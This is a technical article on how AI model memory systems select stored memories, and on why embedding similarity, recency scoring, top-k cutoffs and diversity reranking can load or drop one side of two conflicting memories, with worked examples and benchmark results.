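Google's Gemini has increasingly selected information for itself. In February 2025 it became able to use relevant past chats in its replies, as Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. That August, 9to5Google (2025) reported that a new setting for learning from past chats would be on by default. Users can also save facts and standing instructions. Examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car."

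In January 2026 Google went much further with Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use a person's Gmail, photos and other Google data if they agree. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The software therefore finds and condenses suitable pieces for each request, which Google calls "context packing". The search draws on Google's work on dense retrieval, or search by embeddings.

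Even a standing instruction may not always apply. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini analyses the prompt to determine whether custom instructions, past chats or data from apps could help with the answer. Gemini's published design fits the hypothesis better than that of any other large consumer assistant, because Gemini has far too much material to load all of it and chooses what to load for each request.

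Some of Gemini's known failures look like cases where it loaded one of two conflicting memories without the other. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user buys the first book in a series and returns it the next day, and Gemini later recommends the sequel. A search for the user's reading tastes could easily find the receipt and miss the email about the return. But Venkatachary blames the model's tendency to treat a transaction as a completed action, and doesn't say whether the return email was in the context. In another example, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The search could have missed the correction, or the model could have ignored it.

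Gemini can also use memories too freely. Venkatachary describes a person with an upcoming marathon who asks what kind of socks to buy and gets recommendations only for running socks. If loosely related memories reach the model this easily, two conflicting memories may fairly often reach it together, even in a system with a huge store.

Microsoft publishes less about how its workplace Copilot selects memories. Copilot keeps saved memories, details inferred from chats and custom instructions in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, but Microsoft does not explain which of them reach the model for a given request. The feature that draws on chat history is also new to many customers, since Microsoft scheduled its general release for September and October 2026.

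Microsoft does disclose that Copilot can update or discard details it inferred from old chats, whereas a saved memory stays until the user deletes it. A person might save "I live in Seattle" and then chat for months about life in Portland. Copilot would update the inferred details to Portland but keep the saved memory about Seattle. ChatGPT's older system also combined a fixed list with changing details from chats, so this kind of conflict may be quite common.

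Users of the consumer version of Copilot can look for such conflicts by asking "What do you know about me?", which Microsoft recommends for checking changes to memory. Unlike most questions, this one is related to almost every memory. But Copilot answers with a summary, which can leave out one of the two cities.

### Memory tools for developers

Companies that build their own assistants and agents often use ready-made memory software, which usually chooses what to load into context by similarity search. Mem0, for instance, extracts short facts from conversations and returns the ones that best match a request. Zep stores facts in a graph of people and things linked by their relationships, and searches it by meaning, by keyword and by following the links. Both also try to reconcile new facts with old ones.

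Two other tools offer both search and something closer to a profile. Letta keeps small blocks of text permanently in the context, where the agent can rewrite them, and puts everything else in an archive that the agent has to search. LangMem lets a developer choose between a searchable collection of memories and a single profile that the software updates. A user's home city could therefore always be in the context in one product but have to be searched for in another, even if both products use the same tool.

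The hypothesis applies most directly to products that rely on the searchable parts of these tools. These products are also easier to study because their developers can log what each request loads. With ChatGPT, an outsider sees the reply and perhaps a list of sources, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

### Whether assistants store their own promises

An assistant can contradict its own earlier statements as well as its user's. Suppose a novelist asks for comments on a chapter, and the assistant promises to point out every anachronism from then on. Two months later, it reads a scene set in 1890 and doesn't mention that a character gets a wristwatch from a vending machine. Retrieval can be at fault only if the software stored the promise.

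Most of the examples the makers publish are facts about users or instructions from them. Anthropic lists the user's role, the people in their life, their preferences and their ongoing work. Ongoing work might include something Claude has agreed to do, but the list has no separate category for Claude's promises. The profile Willison got ChatGPT to print was also mostly about him, with some notes on how he liked ChatGPT to respond.

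ChatGPT's record of recent chats in 2025 was even less likely to preserve an assistant's promise. Khemani found that it included the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Willison was relieved, because a mistake by the model in one chat was less likely to affect the next. But the offer about anachronisms would also be lost unless the novelist had repeated it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether dreaming now uses both sides of a conversation.

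Many of an assistant's promises survive as saved user instructions, because the assistant is only agreeing to something the user asked for. If a user says "don't bring up Stan again" and the model agrees, saving the instruction preserves the substance of the promise. When the model volunteers an offer, there is no user instruction to save. Claude can search past conversations and might find the offer there, but it has little reason to look when the user asks for comments on another chapter.

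Stored instructions can lose their exact wording when an assistant replaces a list of saved memories with a summary profile. Paraphrasing may change what a step-by-step rule requires, even if it preserves a simple preference, such as one for quiet restaurants. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had saved workflow rules as memories, including rules for moving context between chat threads, and found the switch to a summary "really disruptive".

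For most chatbots, then, a broken promise probably involves no conflict pair. The software saves at most a record of what the user wanted, so retrieval has no second record to keep apart from it. Agents that keep working between conversations have a greater need to store their own commitments. OpenAI introduced such agents, called dots, in September 2026. A user gives a dot a goal and defines what it may do on its own, and OpenAI confirms that the dot uses the same memory whether the user reaches it by text message or in the app. OpenAI does not specify in the release notes whether that memory includes the dot's own promises.

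## What embedding similarity does to contradictory statements

When two memories directly contradict each other, similarity search is more likely to load them together than to keep them apart. An embedding mostly reflects a text's subject and wording, and a statement and its reversal usually share both. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.9608, an angle of only 16 degrees, between the embeddings of "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same sentence with "Administer" as its first word.

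This closeness is useful in a search engine. Someone asking whether coffee raises blood pressure should find both the studies that found an effect and those that found none. Similarly, when a user asks an assistant for a nearby vet, any record of where the user lives is relevant, but the similarity score cannot show which one is current.

The tests that developers use also give more weight to subject than to negation, as Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. Raters for these tests usually score sentence pairs on a scale from 0, for texts on different topics, to 1, for completely equivalent texts. The scale does not mention negation, so it is unclear how to score a pair like "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white".

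### From two similarities to a third

Two memories can be close to each other without both being close to a request, but there is a limit to how far apart their scores can be. Suppose a request *q* has similarity *r* to memory A, and A has similarity *s* to memory B. The angle between the request and A is then arccos *r*, and the angle between A and B is arccos *s*. The angle between the request and B cannot be larger than the sum of these two, because a detour by way of A is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine falls as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so this upper limit on the angle gives a floor for the similarity:

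cos(*q*, B) ≥ cos(arccos *r* + arccos *s*) = *rs* − √(1 − *r*²) √(1 − *s*²)

The last step is the standard formula for the cosine of a sum. The floor holds whenever neither *r* nor *s* is negative. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives this floor and shows that it is tight, so *r* and *s* alone cannot guarantee a higher score.

If *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.96, the two angles are about 37 and 16 degrees, and B must score at least 0.60. If *s* = 0.5 instead, the second angle is 60 degrees and the minimum drops to −0.12, which is too low to tell us much about B's score.

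In the toy memory store from the first section, the marathon and ankle memories have a similarity of 0.96, and the ankle memory's score for the running plan equals this floor. A real model would probably place the two memories much further apart because they share hardly any wording.

B will usually score well above the floor. The exact formula is

cos(*q*, B) = *rs* + *c* √(1 − *r*²) √(1 − *s*²)

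where *c* compares what is left of the request and of B after we remove the part of each that points along A. It lies between −1 and 1, and the floor is the case where *c* = −1. Let A be "User lives in Seattle" and B "User lives in Portland". If the user asks for a vet, what the request adds to A is about animals, and what B adds is about Portland. These have little to do with each other, so *c* should be near 0 and B should score about *rs*, or 0.77 in the example. If the user asks about "my gym in Seattle", *c* is probably negative and the Portland memory falls behind.

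A question that names neither version of a fact should therefore match both about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. The questions named the athlete but not the team. Cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and the current version first for 46%, and both versions were usually among the top five results. Many requests to an assistant probably leave out the relevant fact in the same way, since people looking for a vet seldom mention their city.

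For the same geometric reason, high cosine similarity cannot be used to identify contradictions. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts a town's population at 1,200, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that says 1,400. The first two both contradict the third. If contradiction meant high similarity, both would have to be close to the third and therefore fairly close to each other, so they would count as contradictory even though they agree. Retrievers trained to find contradictions therefore add a second score to the cosine.

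### A floor on the score is not a place in the context

Top-k retrieval selects memories by rank, so a memory that scores 0.60 is retrieved only if fewer than *k* others score higher. An assistant might store forty memories about a keen runner's shoes, routes and race times, and any of them could take the place of the one that matters.

Whether a score is high also depends on the model. Cao found that models in the E5 family gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to sentence pairs that people had rated close to 0. With such a model, completely unrelated memories can also pass a floor of 0.60.

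Repetition can also keep one side of a direct contradiction out of the search results. Suppose a store has twelve records that mention living in Seattle and one that mentions Portland, and all thirteen match a request about equally well. If small differences in wording effectively randomize their order, a search with *k* = 3 has a 3 in 13 chance (about 23%) of including Portland.

The odds are worse if the request repeats the old value. Banerjee and Usbeck took pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, most often a changed number. They reworded each sentence by translating it into German and back, then used the result as a query. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of 3,932 queries. So if a user writes "I live in Seattle, where should I eat?", the dozen Seattle records will probably all rank above the Portland one.

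### Frias's audit and the problem of wording

Frias studied software that uses cosine similarity for a different purpose, checking whether two texts still mean the same thing. One working system had a "drift guard" that compared a rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. Frias ran it on 56 changes that altered the meaning, including "withhold" to "administer", and it caught none. The lowest similarity was 0.832.

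The guard also raised no alarm for 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything. A stricter threshold would not have helped much. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad changes caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed, and guessing gives 0.5. Even when Frias chose the threshold to suit each of the two sets of test texts, balanced accuracy reached only 0.57 on one and 0.55 on the other. The hardest changes to detect were altered quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", rather than negations. Both could matter in a memory store, for example if one record gives a daily dose as 5 mg and another as 50 mg.

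Frias argues that the usual test, which suggests that embeddings cannot tell a statement from its reversal, is unfair. People typically reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing nearly all the words. In Frias's texts, an instruction and its natural reversal had about 72% of their distinct words in common, compared with about 6% for an instruction and a full restatement. Because of this wording confounder, a test built from such pairs cannot show whether a low score reflects different wording or different meaning.

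To remove it, Frias wrote a balanced set of pairs. Each original instruction or claim had four variants: one agreed with it in similar words, one agreed in different words, one disagreed in similar words and one disagreed in different words. Ten originals for each of two tasks gave 80 pairs. Frias then tested seven embedding models, two of them in two configurations each.

The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen disagreeing pair. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every disagreeing pair scored higher than every agreeing one. When Frias imitated the usual test by comparing closely worded reversals with distantly worded restatements, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task. When the wording was balanced, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815.

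The two best models did even better when Frias compared only reversals and paraphrases that were equally close to the original in wording. Their AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks. The audited system's configuration remained near 0.5.

These figures rest on only ten pairs of each kind. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore means that 90 of 100 possible comparisons came out in the right order, and its confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1. One language model generated the texts, and one person labelled them. The audit shows that some embeddings carry information about whether a statement has been reversed, but not how reliably they do so in general.

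For retrieval, though, whether paraphrases score higher than reversals matters less than how far apart their scores are. In Frias's tests, the average similarities of agreeing and disagreeing pairs differed by at most 0.087. A drift guard needs a similarity threshold within that gap, but a memory search returns both statements if they rank above the rest of the store. The search would therefore often load both even if the embedding model reliably scored reversals slightly lower.

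The small gap is also hard to turn into a warning that two memories conflict. Frias tried correcting for how many words the texts shared. This reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of texts but only 0.53 on another, produced in a separate session.

### Whether newer models handle negation better

Cao ran a similar comparison on nine models, using the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a headline with nearly the same meaning, and a simple negation of the sentence. The negation had a higher similarity score than the headline on eight models, and the two scores were equal on the ninth.

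On a larger set of sentence pairs, the result depended on how good the paraphrase was. When people had rated the two sentences almost equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases, averaged across the models. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time. A tool had made the negations by adding or removing a word, so differences in wording confound these figures too.

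Each item in the NevIR benchmark has two questions that differ in a negation and two documents, one answering each question. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that random ordering would succeed 25% of the time. A model that ignored the negation would rank the same document first for both questions and score 0.

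In *NSFL* (2026), the embedding model BGE-large got 25.6% of the NevIR pairs right and E5-base got 19.1%. A correction applied after training raised these to 50.8% and 43.8%. The correction doubles a document's score for the negated question and subtracts its score for the plain one, which exaggerates the difference the negation makes. But it needs both versions of the question, and a memory search normally has only the one the user typed.

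The type of model seems to matter more than any general improvement over time. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compares 20 models. Those that reduce each text to a single embedding mostly did poorly, except Sentence-T5. Nearly all the cross-encoders, which process both texts together, did well, as did nearly all the models that keep a separate embedding for each piece of a word. Cross-encoders are too slow to run on a whole store for every request, so software typically uses them only to reorder a shortlist produced by a similarity search.

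*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also reports stark differences between methods. One model correctly placed negated sentences further from the original than harmlessly altered ones, while the older FastText method did the reverse. Negation was harder to detect in longer sentences, probably because a single "not" is a smaller part of them.

Special training can help an embedding model tell a changed fact from a change in wording. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took passages averaging 116 words and had a language model write two versions of each, a near-copy with one fact changed (magnesium to beryllium, for example) and a faithful but much wordier rewrite. A small embedding model placed the faithful rewrite closer to the original than the near-copy in only 0.42% of 8,327 cases. Training on such examples raised the figure to 29%, but the model became worse at telling whether one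 short sentence followed from another or contradicted it.

Most of these tests used models with well under a billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But larger models are not reliably better even at ordinary memory retrieval. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 embedding models on finding past events, remarks and experiences. The best averaged 61 out of 100, and a model with 4 billion parameters had the same average as one with 33 million. The benchmark does not test negation.

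### Conflicts that share little wording

The table below compares pairs of contradictory texts, some with much more similar wording than others. The third column applies the bound from earlier in this section to a request with a similarity of 0.8 to the first text in each pair.

| Pair of texts | Similarity | Lowest possible score for the second text | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" | 0.961 | 0.60 | Frias, one pair |
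| Polar bear sentence and its negation | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.52 to 0.63 | Cao, one pair in nine models |
| Passage and near-copy with one fact changed | 0.992 | 0.72 | Adeola, average |
| Passage and faithful, wordier rewrite | 0.827 | 0.32 | Adeola, average |
| Short sentence and freely worded contradiction | 0.299 | −0.33 | Adeola, average |

Scores from different models are not strictly comparable, but the three averages from Adeola come from the same model. In those results, a near-copy with a false fact has a higher floor than a faithful rewrite, while a freely worded contradiction has no useful floor. The last row is only a stand-in for propagated conflicts, because its sentences contradict each other directly and the two sides of a propagated conflict may share even less wording.

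A negative floor means that similarity can keep two memories apart, but doesn't guarantee it. Two memories with a similarity of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart, and a request exactly halfway between them would score 0.81 with each. "Can I still run the marathon on this ankle?" is probably close to both of the runner's memories. A request for next week's running plan is much closer to one of them, and a user who expects the assistant to remember the ankle has no reason to mention it.

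*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) tests requests of this second kind. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, 38 conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds. If the store also held a memory that the user wanted to learn to bake macarons, the two memories would form a propagated conflict, and the recipe request would probably retrieve only the one about baking.

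Li and colleagues tested six memory systems. When asked directly about a stored fact, as in "What am I allergic to?", the systems answered correctly in 76% to 100% of tasks. When the request was indirect, the fact reached the context in only 0.8% to 5.6% of tasks. Switching to embeddings with eight times as many dimensions raised this to between 2.4% and 12%. When the researchers put the fact into the context themselves, the language model handled 84% of the indirect requests correctly, so the model was not the main obstacle.

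They also tried keeping a profile of at most 200 lines in the context for every request. The model then answered 68.8% of the indirect requests correctly, compared with at most 16% for any system that searched. This supports the earlier point that a profile can bring together facts that a search would separate.

However, Li and colleagues chose their tasks to be hard for similarity search. They started with 1,000 candidates, all written so that the request did not name the fact, and discarded 700 because the memory was still an obvious match in wording or subject. The low retrieval rates apply only to the minority that remained. Many requests and memories whose connection depends on background knowledge seem to have enough wording or subject matter in common for a search to connect them.

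The results in *STALE* are consistent with this. Chao and colleagues had a language model write each newer message without mentioning any object or event from the older one, and a second check looked for overlapping vocabulary. Yet when a memory system called LightMem searched its store for entries related to the newer message, the older one was among the top three results in 60.5% of cases. That figure combines same-attribute and propagated conflicts, and the rest of each store came from conversations about unrelated parts of daily life. If someone had discussed cycling for a year, a memory of their broken leg would have to rank above many more memories about bicycles to be retrieved.

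Even two memories that conflict about the same attribute can share little wording if people change how they refer to things. In Murshed's tests, the first record about a person always gave the full name. When every later record used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, cosine similarity ranked the current version first for 11% of questions, down from 46%. The questions still used the full name, so they probably matched the oldest record best. This is less likely to affect memories about the user, because assistants tend to begin them all with "User". But a record that "Katherine lives in Leeds" and a later one about Kate's new flat in York could easily have embeddings that are far apart.

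## How recency, cutoffs and duplicate filters drop one side of a conflict

A similarity search often ranks both sides of a direct conflict near the top, but many systems change the list before the model receives it. They adjust the scores for age and importance, cut the list off, and sometimes remove records that look like repeats. Any of these steps can drop one of the two conflicting memories. Some can also bring in a memory, such as the sprained ankle, that similarity alone would have ranked too low.

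### Adding recency and importance to the score

The best-known scoring rule comes from a simulated town. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used ChatGPT to control 25 characters and kept a running list of everything each character observed. When a character had to act, the software scored every memory on that character's list:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the character's current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives a memory when the software creates it. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Recency is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of hours, in game time, since the software last retrieved the memory. Solving 0.995ʰ = 0.5 gives

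*h* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 ≈ 138 hours

so the recency of an unused memory halves about every 5.8 days. Before adding the three numbers, the software rescales each of them so that the highest value in the store becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory, most retrieval-based systems still use this scheme.

Suppose the runner asks for a running plan two days after the sprain, when the marathon memory is 60 days old. As in the toy store, the request has a similarity of 0.8 to the marathon memory and 0.6 to the ankle memory, but the store is larger and its least similar memory scores 0.3. Rescaling turns the two similarities into relevance values of 1.0 and 0.6. Both memories have an importance of 0.5.

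| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon, 60 days old | 0.0007 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| Ankle, 2 days old | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.89 |
| Marathon, six weeks later | 0.000005 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| Ankle, six weeks later | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.11 |

The last two rows apply when the software has retrieved neither memory in the meantime and the user has kept chatting about other things. Because the user has kept chatting, rescaling hardly changes the recency values.

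With *k* = 1, the assistant retrieves only the injury memory at first and only the marathon memory six weeks later. The ankle memory needs a recency of at least 0.4 to outrank the marathon memory, and it falls below that after about 7.6 days. The assistant would therefore resume scheduling long runs well before the ankle is likely to have healed.

If the runner instead stops using the assistant for those six weeks, the ankle memory is still the newest in the store, so rescaling sets its recency to 1 and it outscores the marathon memory by 2.10 to 1.50.

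Importance can also determine which memory ranks higher. If the language model had rated the marathon 7 and the sprain 3, and other stored memories spanned the full range from 1 to 10, the rescaled values would be 0.67 and 0.22. The marathon memory would then score higher, 1.67 to 1.61, even two days after the injury. Because the model rates each memory only once, a sprain that seemed minor on the first day keeps its low rating even if a doctor later finds a fracture.

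When two memories directly contradict each other, their relevance is usually almost equal, so recency puts the newer one first. That is the right order for a user who has moved from Seattle to Portland, but it also separates two records that similarity alone would have ranked side by side. Suppose the user asks for a vet, the Seattle memory is 60 days old with a relevance of 1.0, and the Portland memory is two days old with a relevance of 0.98. If both have an importance of 0.5, the Seattle memory's total score is 1.50 and the Portland memory's is 2.27. A week-old memory about the user's cat, with a relevance of 0.7 and the same importance, scores 1.63 and ranks between them. A few more like it would push the Seattle memory out of a short list.

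Here the separation helps the reply, but the store still contains both cities, and the model has had no chance to detect the conflict.

### What later systems changed

The 5.8-day half-life is measured in game time, which real assistants don't use, and it is short for facts about a person. The *Memory* documentation for CrewAI, a toolkit for building teams of agents, lists a default half-life of 30 days and weights of 0.5 for similarity, 0.3 for recency and 0.2 for importance.

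A longer half-life does not necessarily keep the newer memory ahead for longer, because it also slows the decay of the older memory's recency score. With relevance values of 1.0 and 0.6, CrewAI's default weights would keep the ankle memory ahead for only about four days after the sprain.

However, CrewAI's documentation describes no rescaling. It gives the formula for similarity as 1 / (1 + distance), which narrows the gaps between values. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine, similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.83 and 0.71, and the ankle memory stays ahead for about eight weeks. Whether a running plan accounts for the injury can therefore depend on how the system calculates similarity, which few users could find out.

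CrewAI recommends a half-life of 7 days and a recency weight of 0.5 for notes on a fast-moving project, and 180 days and a weight of 0.1 for lasting decisions about how software is built. With a weight of 0.1, recency can add at most 0.1 to a score, so it can reorder only memories whose scores were already close.

OpenClaw's *Memory search* describes an agent that keeps its memories as notes in files and has an optional recency rule, which multiplies a note's score by a recency factor instead of adding one. With the default half-life of 30 days, a month-old note keeps 50% of its original score. On the day of the running plan, the marathon memory would score 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and the ankle memory 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Six weeks later they would score 0.08 and 0.22. Both scores shrink by the same factor, so the ankle memory always outranks the marathon memory for that request, even after the injury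 has healed.

Multiplying also lowers the scores of old memories much more. After a year, a note's weight has fallen by a factor of about 4,600, so a search would be very unlikely to load a note about an allergy that the user mentioned only once. OpenClaw deals with this by exempting "evergreen" files, such as its main memory file, from decay.

The exemption helps if the allergy is in the main file, but it can also protect an outdated fact. If the main file lists Seattle and a newer daily note lists Portland, the note loses half its weight every month while the main file's entry loses none. The older address then gets further ahead as time passes, which reverses the usual effect of recency weighting.

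### How using a memory keeps it in use

Park and colleagues' software restarts a memory's recency clock each time it retrieves that memory. *Time-weighted integration*, a page in the documentation for LangChain, another popular toolkit, describes the same design, in which frequently accessed items stay "fresh" and score higher. CrewAI's formula uses a memory's age, so retrieving a memory does not refresh it.

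Refreshing keeps useful memories from fading, but it also favors whichever side of a conflict the software has been using. Suppose the runner asks for a new plan every Sunday, and the software loads only one memory each time. A week after the software last loaded the marathon memory, that memory's recency is 0.995¹⁶⁸ = 0.43, for a total score of 1.93. If the runner sprains an ankle on a Friday, the ankle memory scores 1.89 that Sunday, slightly less than the marathon memory. The software then loads and refreshes the marathon memory again, while the ankle memory's recency keeps falling.

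The opposite can also happen. In the table above, the ankle memory scored higher on the first request because the software had not used the marathon memory for 60 days. If the runner then asks for a plan every Sunday, the software retrieves the ankle memory each time, with a score of 1.53 against 1.50 for the marathon memory. The ankle memory would stay ahead for as long as the weekly requests continued, even after the ankle had healed. If the runner asked every ten days instead, the ankle memory's score would drop to 1.40 before the next request, and the marathon memory would rank first.

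So two users with identical stored facts can get different advice for months because the software happened to load a different memory first. The first section's estimate of how long a conflict would survive relies on requests being independent. Refreshing makes later requests depend on earlier ones, so a pair that starts out separated is more likely to stay separated than that estimate implies.

The same mechanism can also keep a pair together. If *k* is large enough to load both the marathon and the ankle memories, each request refreshes both, making both more likely to be loaded next time.

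### Where the list stops

Scores only rank the memories. The software keeps two conflicting memories out of the same context when it loads the higher-ranked one and stops before it reaches the other. It can decide where to stop in several ways.

Top-k retrieval gives the model both memories only if the lower-ranked one is among the top *k* results. Zep's *Searching the graph* gives a default limit of 10 results. *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) reports cases in which ten was just too few. In one, a user asked how many years older their grandmother was than they were. The memory giving the grandmother's age as 75 ranked first and another about her 75th birthday party ranked sixth, but the memory giving the user's age as 32 ranked eleventh. With ten memories loaded, one language model answered 1 year and another answered 52, instead of the correct 43.

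Other facts ranked much lower. When someone asked which ailment a man called Sam had because of his weight, a general warning from his doctor ranked fourth, while the memory of his gastritis diagnosis ranked 41st. The software has the same problem here as with the marathon and the ankle, although these memories do not contradict each other. It needs two memories about somewhat different things, and the request resembles one much more than the other.

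A score threshold works differently because whether a memory loads depends only on its own score. If the software loads every memory with a similarity of at least 0.7, a request for a running plan brings in the marathon memory at 0.8 but not the ankle memory at 0.6, even if the store contains nothing else. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings in both.

The geometric floor from the previous section is more useful for thresholds than for top-k retrieval. In that section's example, the contradicting memory had to score at least 0.60, so any threshold below 0.60 always lets both memories through, no matter how many others match. But developers often combine a threshold with a maximum number of memories, and then higher-scoring memories can again push out one of the two.

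The software can also limit the total length of what it loads. Park and colleagues' system loaded the top-ranked memories that fit into the model's context. Under a token budget, long records leave less room for others. A budget of 500 tokens has room for 25 facts of 20 tokens each, but only two chat excerpts of 200 tokens. A system that stores whole passages may therefore run out of space after loading the first of two home addresses, which would easily fit together as short facts.

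### The case for loading more

Developers have a good reason to loosen these limits, because doing so can greatly improve answers. Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026), in *Memanto*, tested their own company's memory software on two benchmarks, changing its settings in steps. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each about a chat history of roughly 50 sessions, and LoCoMo's questions are about dialogues of up to 35 sessions.

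| Change | Most memories loaded | Minimum score | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.15 | 56.6% | 76.2% |
| Load more | 40 | 0.10 | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| Improve the prompts | 40 | 0.10 | 79.2% | 82.9% |
| Load more again | 100 | 0.05 | 85.0% | 86.3% |

Abtahi and colleagues attribute a gain of 28.4 percentage points on LongMemEval to raising *k* from 10 to 100. Better prompts account for 2.2 of those points, and the looser limits account for the other 26.2. The researchers lowered the minimum score each time they raised *k*, so the results do not show which change mattered more. The minimum scores use the product's own scale and are not cosine similarities.

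The errors that remained at *k* = 40 usually occurred because the search had missed a crucial sentence, not because the extra material had confused the model. The paper concludes that memory systems should favour recall, meaning that it is better to load some irrelevant memories than to miss a relevant one. The drawbacks are modest. Going from 10 to 40 memories roughly quadrupled the number of tokens per question, and accuracy levelled off above about 60 memories.

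If the ranking stays the same, loading more memories can't separate a pair that was already loaded together, so co-retrieval can only go up. Feng and Fan's results give a rough idea of how fast. For 1,536 LoCoMo questions, they checked whether the loaded memories covered every past session the answer depended on. Under the software's ordinary ranking, the memories did so for 77.1% of questions at *k* = 10 and 86.2% at *k* = 20. These figures include questions that depend on a single session, so they are higher than they would be for pairs of memories alone.

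Whether *k* is large depends on the size of the store. The 80 ChatGPT users in Zannettou's study averaged about 26 saved memories each. For a typical user in that group, a search with *k* = 40 and no minimum score would load every memory, including both sides of any conflict. For an agent with 2,000 memories, even *k* = 100 loads 5% of the store.

Loading more material does not always help the model, though. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, on LoCoMo questions with different amounts of material. Each answer was scored by how far its words overlapped with those of the correct answer. The model scored 33.5 out of 100 with the whole history (about 18,500 tokens per question), 36.5 with the 20 most similar passages (about 8,600 tokens), and 44.0 with the paper's own system, xMemory (4,700 tokens).

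Both findings can be true. Abtahi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, which could probably ignore irrelevant memories more easily, and they never loaded all the memories at once. Developers who pay for every token may still prefer a few well-chosen memories to a long list of loosely related ones, and a common way to improve a short list is to remove repetition.

### Choosing memories that differ from one another

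Hu and colleagues argue that an agent's memories are unusually repetitive because they come from one continuous history. A search for the most similar passages therefore returns several versions of the same thing and can miss the small update that matters.

An old remedy from document search is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. The software picks memories one at a time, rewarding each candidate for being close to the request and penalising it for being close to a memory it has already picked. For a candidate *m*, a request *q* and the set *S* of memories picked so far, the score is

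MMR(*m*) = λ cos(*q*, *m*) − (1 − λ) max cos(*m*, *s*)

where the maximum is over all *s* in *S*. With λ = 1, this is ordinary similarity ranking. With λ = 0, only novelty counts. *DOVA* (2026), which describes a group of agents that carry out research together, uses a default of 0.5 for its memory search. Zep and OpenClaw also offer maximal marginal relevance as an option.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and a user who has moved to Portland asks for a nearby vet. The software has already picked the memory most similar to the request, which is the old address.

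| Memory | Similarity to request | Similarity to first pick | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Seattle | 0.80 | (first pick) | |
| Lives in Portland | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.39 − 0.48 = −0.09 |
| Owns an elderly cat | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |

Ordinary ranking with *k* = 2 would have loaded both the Seattle and Portland memories. Maximal marginal relevance loads the Seattle memory and the one about the cat, so the assistant recommends a vet in the wrong city. The formula treats the Portland memory as a repeat because a contradiction can be as close to the original as a paraphrase is.

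Raising *k* by a few places may not help. A memory with no similarity to the request or to the first pick scores 0, which is still higher than the Portland memory's −0.09. As the software picks more memories, the Portland memory's penalty can grow but never shrink, so the software won't pick it until every other remaining candidate scores lower. For the Portland memory to take second place instead of the cat memory, λ would have to be above 0.73. Even at 0.7, which Carbonell and Goldstein suggest for searches focused on a particular topic, the cat memory scores 0.29 and the Portland memory 0.26.

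The damage depends on how many candidates the software chooses from. It usually runs an ordinary similarity search first, then applies maximal marginal relevance to the results. If the search returns 200 memories and the software keeps ten, many others could take the Portland memory's place. If the search returns ten and the software keeps them all, the formula changes only their order.

The same numbers have the opposite effect for the runner. The first pick is now "Training for a marathon", "Wants to finish the marathon in under four hours" replaces the Portland memory, and the sprained ankle replaces the cat. Ordinary ranking with *k* = 2 would load both marathon memories. Maximal marginal relevance loads one of them and the ankle memory, so the model can see the conflict. The method tends to drop one side of a contradiction when the two memories share most of their wording and to load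 both when they conflict across different subjects, roughly the reverse of similarity search.

Carbonell and Goldstein considered ordinary relevance ranking appropriate when relevant documents are few or when it is very important not to miss any. Both conditions often apply to a changed address, which the user may have mentioned only once, so their advice suggests some caution about filtering duplicates.

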